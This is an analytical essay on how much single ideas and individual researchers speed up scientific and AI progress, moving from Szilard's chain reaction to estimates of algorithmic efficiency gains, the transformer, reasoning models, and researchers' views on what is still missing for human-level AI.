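The economist Fabian Waldinger studied the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933, which let him compare university departments that lost many of their best people with departments that lost none. In a 2012 paper, he found no clear effect on the productivity of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in the affected departments. But in a 2016 paper, he estimated that losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's overall output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments typically differ), and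 that the loss persisted for decades. Wartime bombing that destroyed 10% of a department's buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect disappeared.

Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so Germany lost more than the world did. The two economists' results are evidence against the belief that a field stops when its best scientist leaves or dies. But neither economist could observe the ideas the missing scientists would have had, so the results can't rule out that a few of these deaths delayed something important by many years.

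### Rutherford, Szilard and the chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reasons. The year before, two physicists in his Cambridge laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts of energy, but nearly all the protons missed. Suppose each proton carries half a million electronvolts and one in a hundred million hits. The energy that comes out is then:

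17 million ÷ (500,000 × 100 million) ≈ 1/3,000,000

of what went in. A better machine would not have closed a gap that large.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in *The Times*. By his own later account, he was crossing a street in London that month when he thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If the nuclei of some element each split after absorbing one neutron, and released two, each split could cause two more. After 80 doublings, about 10²⁴ nuclei would have split, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

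The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells this story in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) as a warning to people who dismiss human-level AI, and treats nuclear power as having gone from impossible to essentially solved within a day. But Szilard did not know which element would work, or whether any would. He suspected beryllium and later indium, and both were wrong. He had patented the chain reaction in 1934 and given the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer any point in keeping the patent.

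That same week, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin reported that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, an element of little more than half its weight. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two, a process Frisch named fission. Physicists in several countries immediately wanted to know whether it also released neutrons:

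- In Paris, Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot and Lew Kowarski published evidence on 18 March 1939 that it did. In April they estimated about 3.5 neutrons per fission.
- At Columbia University, Szilard and Walter Zinn found about two. A separate team there under Enrico Fermi submitted its own result at the same time, in mid-March.
- In Leningrad, Georgy Flerov and Lev Rusinov reached a similar conclusion that spring.

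The modern figure is about 2.4. On 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech, Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

Szilard was more than five years ahead of these measurements, but his idea probably saved only weeks. Joliot speculated about explosive nuclear chain reactions in his Nobel lecture of December 1935, while Szilard's patent was still secret. Nobody could do much with the idea until fission was discovered. The next step was then obvious to several groups, and someone would have taken it that spring without Szilard.

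Fission could have been discovered before 1938. Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but neither she nor anyone else tested the idea. For four years, skilled groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris misread their results because they all assumed that a nucleus could only lose small fragments. In the model, this means every group had a very low r. Adding more groups with the same assumption would have helped less than the formula predicts.

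Rutherford was right about protons, but he was wrong to generalise from them to methods nobody had thought of yet. Szilard's optimism was no better supported in 1933, because whether his idea would work depended on a property of uranium that neither man knew. If each fission had led on average to only 0.8 more, 1,000 fissions would have dwindled to about 107 after ten rounds, and his idea would have been useless.

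Szilard's later work may have saved more time than his idea did. He helped persuade Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939 about atomic bombs, and he pressed manufacturers for graphite pure enough for a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which was very scarce.

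## How much have single ideas sped up AI so far?

Unlike Leo Szilard's chain reaction, which was useless until somebody found the right element, most ideas in AI make something that already works more efficient or better, so their value is easier to measure. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compare very different methods by estimating how many times more training compute would have improved performance by the same amount. They call this multiple the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method lets a model match an older one with 10²³ operations of training instead of 10²⁴, the method's compute-equivalent gain is 10.

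Davidson and colleagues looked at ways of improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Most helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase, though different methods helped with different tasks. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

### Converting compute into time

The faster everything else improves, the less time an idea saves. Researchers multiply training compute by the efficiency of the methods to get "effective compute". If this grows by a factor g each year, it grows by gᵗ in t years. A field without the idea therefore needs t years to make up a gain of G, where gᵗ = G, or:

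t = ln G ÷ ln g

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that better methods cut the training compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. Computing budgets are growing as well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), from a research institute that tracks the industry, puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. A tenfold idea is then worth:

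- ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years, if only methods improve
- ln 10 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 0.7 years, if compute grows too

The lower figure is usually the relevant one, because companies keep buying chips whether or not anybody has the idea. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that AI companies regularly find improvements equivalent to about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. With effective compute growing thirtyfold a year, these improvements equal about 20 days, two and a half months and eight months of growth.

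Even these figures are upper limits, because the formula assumes that nobody else would ever find the idea. Suppose a researcher finds a tenfold idea in 2028, and human-level AI arrives in January 2035 with the idea but would arrive in September 2035 if nobody ever found it. If a second researcher would have found the idea in 2029, the field would still have had the full gain long before 2035, and human-level AI would arrive in January either way. The first researcher made AI better for a year but did not bring human-level AI any closer, unless the early start led to further ideas or attracted money.

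### How fast do methods improve?

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and started from a formula that predicts a model's error:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L measures how badly the model predicts text, N is its number of weights, and D is the amount of text it trained on. E is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants to fit to the data. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed amounts, and estimated those amounts from the results. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They estimated that the transformer, the design behind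 most large language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of progress in methods.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho has since criticised his own study for assuming that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. Simpler approaches have problems too. One approach is to find successive models that reach the same level with less compute and draw a line through them. But GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later, and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, a year would bring an improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

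The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also uses fitted lines, but combines many of them with weights that its author chose by judgement. Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though he adds that his guess might change from day to day.

| Source | Yearly gain from methods | Range | A tenfold idea's worth, methods alone | The same, with compute growing fivefold |
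|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 1.5 to 64, after a later update | 2.1 years | 10 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 1.3 years | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 1 year | 7 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | – | 7 months | 5 months |

The estimates of yearly progress differ by a factor of twenty, but the months in the last column differ only by a factor of two, so the value of one efficiency gain is less uncertain than the speed of the whole field. Even if methods improve only 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold idea is worth about 14 months of progress once growing compute is included.

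### Most of the gain came from very few ideas

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are not that different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace where such gains came from. They took a small transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the separate gains, including the switch to the transformer, multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Accurate estimates of what each component contributed could therefore overstate total progress when combined.

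Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can instead use any earlier word directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated this trend to a gap of about 77 times at 2017 training budgets, and credited the switch to transformers with a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency at 2023 budgets.

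Apart from the transformer, only one idea that Gundlach and colleagues studied became more valuable with scale. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that laboratories had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets, and everything besides this correction and the transformer gave a combined 2.6-fold gain. The total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues divide the credit using logarithms, which gives 88% of it to the transformer and the 2022 correction.

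Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the transformer's worth in years. Without it, methods would have improved by a factor of 3,360 ÷ 352 ≈ 9.5 in eleven years, or about 1.23 a year. The compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. So:

ln 352 ÷ ln (1.23 × 4.1) ≈ 3.6 years

By one calculation, language models in 2023 would have been about three and a half years behind where they were if nobody had found the transformer or anything as good. The calculation assumes that investors would have paid for the same amount of compute, which is doubtful if the models had been much worse. It also depends on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude from experiments with models of at most 29 million weights. Researchers have spent years learning how to tune transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so the true gap may be smaller.

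If the result is right, one old idea has become more valuable simply because companies buy more computers, and studies of yearly progress have counted its growing gains as new invention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the same point, and includes a guess that other improvements to the learning method itself have added less than a factor of ten since 2018. Multiplying a sixfold yearly gain from methods by a fivefold yearly gain in compute would then count some progress twice. If methods only double each year, effective compute grows tenfold a year, and an idea that gives a tenfold gain equals a full year of progress instead of eight months.

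Better data is another large part of the gain, and it depends less on individual insight. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Patel and Han combined each year's publicly known model designs from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections. At their largest scale, the compute-equivalent gain was 12.0 times from better data and 3.7 times from better designs. The newer collections draw on far more of the internet, and their makers use programs to pick out useful pages. Many people can do such work by trial and error. Patel and Han used small models, however, and they think the main value of design research was making very large training runs possible, which a compute-equivalent gain does not capture.

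Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests this might come from multiplying a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for using the chips better, and 8 for better data. These factors are guesses, but no single idea has to explain much of the fall.

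### Backpropagation and the 2012 image result

Backpropagation is one of the clearest examples of an idea that enabled progress in AI, because it makes training a network with many layers practical. To improve a network, a computer has to calculate how changing each weight would affect the error. It could change one weight at a time and run the network again after each change, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs for every small step. Backpropagation starts from the error and works backwards through the layers, calculating the effect of every weight with only as much computation as a few runs.

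Several people discovered backpropagation independently. Engineers working on rocket control used a similar calculation around 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis, without neural networks in mind. Paul Werbos discussed using it for neural networks in his 1974 Harvard thesis and published an application in 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun each described it in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous with a 1986 paper in Nature, but others would probably have done so within a few years without them.

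The method then needed faster computers and more data. Better training techniques alone would have had a limited effect. Ho and colleagues describe how the researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. He kept the network the same size but used techniques from the next three decades, which cut its errors by 60%.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, working in Toronto, built the network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012. They entered it in a competition where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. Their network missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. They used a type of network that LeCun had developed in the 1980s, and trained it with backpropagation on two graphics cards made for computer games. For training they had 1.2 million labelled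 photographs, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had spent years collecting.

Other researchers already had most of this. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had trained similar networks on graphics cards, and in 2011 they won a contest for recognising traffic signs, making fewer mistakes than people did. Someone would probably have tried such a network on ImageNet within a year or two. The Toronto team's result still mattered a great deal because it convinced the rest of the field, and a year later most leading entries used the same approach. By 2019, researchers could match the 2012 network with 44 times less training compute.

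### The transformer and reasoning models

Eight researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017. They listed themselves in random order and described their contributions as equal, though a note in the paper credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace the LSTM's word-by-word processing with attention. Attention lets a network weigh which other words matter for the one it is processing. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added it to older translation programs in 2014. The new idea was to rely on it almost entirely, so a computer could process all the words of a training text at once.

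A month earlier, a team at Facebook seeking the same advantage had published a translation system that also avoided reading word by word. It used a design borrowed from image recognition, with attention only as a secondary component. Several large companies were working on faster translation, so the transformer seems unlikely to have stayed undiscovered until 2023. A delay of one or two years seems more likely than the three and a half that the calculation allows, though nobody can check this.

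The idea of training models to reason spread even faster. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model it had trained to write out long chains of steps before answering, rewarding chains that led to good answers. In 2022, Google researchers had shown that models solve more problems if they write out their working, and a Stanford-led team had trained a model on its own successful working. DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks after OpenAI. On 20 January 2025, it published the finished version with its method, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, described a similar method the same day.

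Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much training compute OpenAI's idea was worth. Ho and Arden Berg plotted the test scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their training compute, and used the trend to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it would need about nine times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4o had used. Across several tests and models, the gain was roughly tenfold, with individual estimates between 1 and 100 times. Some of the gain comes from letting the model think for longer each time someone uses it, which costs money. About 10% of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement.

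A tenfold gain would equal about eight months of progress, but the trend since the first reasoning models appeared suggests a larger effect. Epoch AI's index of model ability has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Two years at the faster pace add 28 points, which would take 4.7 years at the slower pace. By that estimate, the idea would have saved nearly three years.

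The larger figure is probably too high, because companies would have improved ordinary models faster if they hadn't moved their effort to reasoning models. But the smaller figure counts only the first generation of reasoning models. Reasoning gave companies a new way to turn compute into ability, which they have used ever since, and a single multiplier doesn't capture the value of that. It is also unclear how much of this value to credit to OpenAI, since its rivals may have been only months from trying the same thing.

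### How long does an advantage last?

Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the lag between the best closed models and these open ones is a measure of how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI estimates a lag of four months, or 8 points on its index, for the period from January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points take nearly seven months, so the four-month estimate may understate the lag. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

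SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* points out that averages hide a cycle. A leading laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, then its rivals work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. They do this with far less money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

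But copying is much easier than discovery. A follower knows that the idea works, and can often train its own model on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Followers who caught up in four months might therefore have taken longer to find the idea on their own, depending on how many of them were looking for it, and where.

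Fast copying shortens the time that OpenAI or Google can profit from an idea, but it also lets everyone else build on that idea sooner. An AI researcher whose work leaks out within months may therefore speed up the field more than one who keeps their work secret, as the Wrights did.

### How much does one researcher contribute?

Paul Christiano is one of the few researchers who have tried to estimate how much their own work sped up AI. In 2017, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person, about 900 times, which of two short clips looked better. Companies later used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT.

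In a 2023 essay, Christiano judged that his work on training models with human feedback had done little to speed up AI. He argued that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that the more important human feedback became, the more certain it was that someone else would have developed it. He works on making AI safe and would not want to have hastened dangerous systems, so he has a reason to prefer a low estimate. OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback that had 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This shows that the method was valuable, but Christiano's argument is mostly about how soon others would have developed it.

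In its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project treats "research taste", the ability to choose informative experiments, as a separate skill. It assumes that the best researchers have several times as much of it as the median researcher at a leading company. This assumption is based on people's impressions, because nobody has given two researchers the same compute and compared their results over a year.

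Suppose a company divides its compute equally among ten teams, and one team's leader gets four times as much progress from each experiment as the other leaders do. If each of the other teams makes one unit of progress a year, the company makes 9 + 4 = 13. With an average leader on that team, it would make 10 a year and need about three and a half more months to reach 13. The effect on the whole field would be smaller, because other companies are working at the same time.

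Adding more people may not make up for losing such a leader. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises economic models in which research depends only on the total amount of effort. Such models imply that enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and he is probably right, but the example shows only that Radford is hard to replace with students. Google and Anthropic have researchers much closer to his level.

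Companies behave as if a few people matter enormously. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer, the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years.

These sums say less about acceleration than they seem to. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, someone who makes it 1% more efficient saves $100 million a year. Yet with effective compute growing thirtyfold, a 1% gain brings the future forward by:

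ln 1.01 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 0.003 years, or about one day

A company may also pay a researcher for what they know about a rival's methods, or to keep them from working for the rival. High pay is good evidence that an employer considers a researcher hard to replace this year, but it can't show that the world would have taken much longer to find the idea without that researcher.

Meta's results fit this reading. Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026 after the hiring campaign, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 157.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro from the month before. At 14 points a year, that gap is about two months, and the margins of error overlap. The new staff may well have helped Meta catch up, but its computers helped too, and neither put it clearly ahead.

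### Can a successful idea delay progress?

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed its first test, thinks a success can slow progress. In a podcast interview in June 2024, he said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, TechRadar, October 2026). He argued that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their research, and that excitement about language models had drawn people and money away from everything else.

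The results since then count against the idea that the field got stuck. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) counts at least four changes in the dominant approach to language models in eight years. Three months after Chollet's interview, OpenAI began the latest of these in earnest, the move to reasoning models and agents that use tools. The company's Astra model has since done well on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's own test of how quickly a system learns unfamiliar rules. Open models follow closely behind, so secrecy does not seem to have stopped ideas from spreading either.

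However, Chollet's claim is about what people would have discovered if they had worked on something else, and no score can settle that. All four changes still used large networks that learn from text. Gundlach and colleagues also describe how a better design could go unnoticed. An idea that helps only at large scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small experiment, and any new design is compared with a transformer that thousands of people have spent years tuning. Its inventor would need a great deal of compute to show that it is better, and companies prefer to give compute to methods that already work.

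A successful idea can plausibly delay others, but Chollet's figure of five to ten years is a very large delay. Forecasters on Metaculus expect their "first general AI system" in 2032. If they are right, his figure implies that without OpenAI's influence, researchers would have built such a system by another route between 2022 and 2027. No other approach was close in 2022, and nobody has described one in enough detail to show that it would have been ready by 2027.

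## Could one further idea bring human-level AI much closer?

One idea could bring human-level AI several years closer if nobody can build such AI without the idea and few other people are looking for it. An idea that only saves compute would usually move the date much less, because other researchers would probably find it before they needed it. Several leading researchers think something is missing, but they disagree about what it is.

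### A few insights and a short program

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game Doom, left Meta to work on AGI at his own company, Keen Technologies. In a February 2023 interview with Dallas Innovates, *John Carmack’s ‘Different Path’ to Artificial General Intelligence*, he said it felt as if we were "a half-dozen more insights away" from matching biological minds. He expects the program to have a few tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could write, compared with 20 to 30 million for the Chrome browser. His evidence is the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information, perhaps 40 megabytes of it for the brain.

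At 40 characters a line, 40 megabytes is a million lines of code, not tens of thousands. Carmack thinks the genome uses its space wastefully, which might close some of that gap. A bigger problem is that a short program can be very hard to find. A twelve-digit combination is short, but someone trying one a second could need 32,000 years to find it. Carmack himself notes that the core code of GPT-3 is only thousands of lines long, so the work of typing it out was not what held people back.

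He told Dallas Innovates that it would be "incredibly hubristic" to be confident of beating OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories, and suggested his chances were a couple of percent. He worked independently because the big companies hire from the same pool of academics and can copy each other within a couple of months, so one more person doing the same work would add little. By 2025 he was teaching a robot to play a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick, according to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025). Unlike many simulations, a real console keeps running while the player thinks.

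Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes a bolder case in *Foom & Doom* (2025). Humans worked out farming, mathematics and rocketry with nobody to imitate, though evolution hadn't selected them for any of these. Byrnes concludes that the brain has a fairly simple core learning method that works on almost any subject. He thinks language models lack it and depend heavily on imitating what people have written. He guesses that once somebody gets such a method to do anything impressive, superintelligence might be at most 30 person-years of research away, or fifteen people working for two years.

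Estimates of the brain's computing power give him some support. Carlsmith's central estimate is 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations in a person's first twenty years. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, over thirty times as many, and GPT-4 could not do most of what a twenty-year-old can. So there is probably a way to learn with much less computation, unless evolution did most of the brain's learning in advance. But that way of learning may not be simple. The brain could rely on hundreds of special-purpose parts that evolved separately, in which case no single insight would reproduce how it learns.

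### Learning from experience

Learning from experience is the ability researchers most often say AI lacks. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. In May 2026 Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

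People often credit Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, with the view that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in April 2026 he listed continual learning, memory and more consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. One discovery might solve all three, or each might take several. He now illustrates what he expects of AGI by asking whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could make Einstein's discoveries of 1905, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

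In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI might be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three, and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer" in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. In ten months, the early end of his range had moved about two years earlier, and the late end about six years earlier. He seems to expect the missing pieces to come from work already under way. Tom's Guide reports that he has admitted using urgent language partly to make governments and the public pay attention, so his dates may be slightly too early. But if he is right, AGI is at most about three years away, so no idea today could bring it forward by more than that.

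Richard Sutton expects a much bigger change. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In July 2026 he left Carmack's company to found Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that current methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking". In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, which is about what a brain uses, while a single Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700 watts.

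Part of the problem he describes is well documented. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Sutton and his colleagues trained networks on long sequences of small tasks, such as telling two kinds of object apart, and found that the networks gradually got worse at learning. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few little-used units to random values so that the network always has fresh ones. Sutton now says that related ideas make another problem, forgetting old knowledge while learning new things, "totally curable". The published experiments used networks far smaller than a leading language model, so they don't show whether he is right.

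Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 and now works at his own company, AMI Labs, wants to change what AI systems predict. A language model predicts the next word, and many video models predict pixels. LeCun's design, JEPA, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary. For a film of a tree in the wind, it could predict that the branches will sway without guessing the position of every leaf. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that a robot using one version of JEPA followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

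The same article compares a learner driver in Florida, who needs 50 hours of supervised driving, with Waymo's driverless cars, which have covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, the learner drives 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far. This overstates the learner's advantage, because the learner has already spent some sixteen years watching things move, and a company that wants its cars to be safer than people must meet a higher standard than a driving test. Even so, the gap is large enough to make a better way of learning plausible.

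Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 ImageNet network and co-founded OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. He told an interviewer that it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer. Sam Altman expressed a similar view in March 2026, betting that a new architecture could be found that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, according to Marcus in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*.

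Marcus treats this as a retreat from Altman's earlier statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But the two statements are compatible, because OpenAI could know one way to build AGI and still expect to find a more efficient one. Altman's new architecture could be that more efficient way, whereas Sutton and LeCun are looking for ideas that would make human-level AI possible.

### Why one idea might not be enough

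Sutton also wrote the best-known warning against relying on human cleverness, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which looks back on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped at first. But as computing got cheaper, general methods that could use more of it, mainly search and learning, outperformed those programs by a wide margin.

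Sutton can consistently ask for new ideas, because search and learning are ideas too and somebody had to invent the versions that worked. People sometimes cite his essay as if it showed that only compute matters. His lesson does count against designing special modules for particular abilities. A researcher who builds one for, say, understanding other people's intentions may see quick gains, but a general learner with ten times the compute may later outperform it.

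Scaling has kept working so far, and Transformer finds little hard evidence that it will stop soon, though many prominent people expect it to. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in 2026 OpenAI's Greg Brockman considered himself "70 to 80% there" on AGI and described a forthcoming model as the product of about two years of research. He has obvious commercial reasons to say so. But if companies can reach AGI by continuing with current methods, a new idea can only save them time.

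Robin Hanson thinks progress mostly consists of many small improvements, in AI as elsewhere. In a 2018 blog post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, he used citations to measure how much individual papers matter. A few papers in every field get far more citations than the rest, but he found no sign that the pattern is more extreme in computer science. Citations are a weak measure of how much compute an idea saves, though, and the estimate that two ideas account for 88% of efficiency gains in language models since 2012 is evidence against his view. Hanson may still be right that making a capable model dependable takes many small improvements.

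Bakshi (2026) makes a more sweeping argument in *What General Intelligence Requires*. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is that a system's symbols must connect to the things they stand for. He argues that the requirements belong to different levels of description and that none reduces to another, in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's sense of the term. Money, for example, can be coins, paper or entries in a computer, so it can't be defined in terms of physics. Bakshi concludes that no single architectural advance can produce AGI, because progress at one level is not by itself progress at the others.

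That conclusion doesn't follow, because one change can meet requirements at several levels even if no law translates between them. For example, a lighter engine can make an aeroplane both fly better and cost less, although nobody can define the economic term "cheap" in terms of aerodynamics. Bakshi's list also covers everything he thinks intelligence needs, including anything machines already have. If a system already met 22 of the 23 requirements, one idea could supply the last. He allows that some of the 23 may turn out to be less fundamental than he thinks, and he offers five predictions that could prove him wrong.

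The number of missing ideas still matters a great deal to anyone hoping to find one. Suppose that six are missing, as Carmack guessed, and that separate teams would find them after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 years. Human-level AI would then arrive in year 8. A researcher who found the slowest idea today would bring that forward to year 5, but finding any of the other five today would save no time, because the slowest would still take 8 years. If each idea builds on the one before, however, finding any of them a year sooner would bring human-level AI a year closer.

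### From an idea to a working system

Because some methods help only in large models, someone with a good idea often needs a lot of compute to show that it works. Suppose a company has 200 untested ideas, one of them a breakthrough, and enough compute for ten large experiments a year. If it tests them in random order, it will take about ten years on average to reach the breakthrough. Small experiments that rule out 90% of the ideas would cut this to about a year, but only if they don't rule out the breakthrough.

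The idea then has to work with everything else in the system. A leading model combines many methods that engineers have tuned to each other and to the chips. If a new method needs data arranged in a way that slows the chips, the company may lose more speed than it gains. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that some ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. One of her examples is the capsule network, which Geoffrey Hinton and others designed to recognise objects from different angles. It relied on operations that the usual chips and software handled badly.

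Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) offers some evidence on how much compute limits research. In March 2024 its interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. That makes 900 times as much thinking. Compute for experiments would grow only as fast as it had in recent years. The researchers then estimated how quickly the field would advance:

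| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Would take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5 to 10 times |

Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog waiting for compute. A 900-fold increase is nearly ten doublings. If each doubling speeds up progress by the same proportion, a total speed-up of 2 to 20 times means that doubling the amount of thinking makes progress only about 7% to 36% faster.

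The researchers disagreed about how much more progress better thinking could get from the same compute. One thought that choosing experiments almost perfectly would not be much better than what competent people already do. Another suspected that a few experiments are far more useful than the rest, so better choices could help a lot. They also warned that small tests can miss methods that work on larger models. One said that training with human feedback works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

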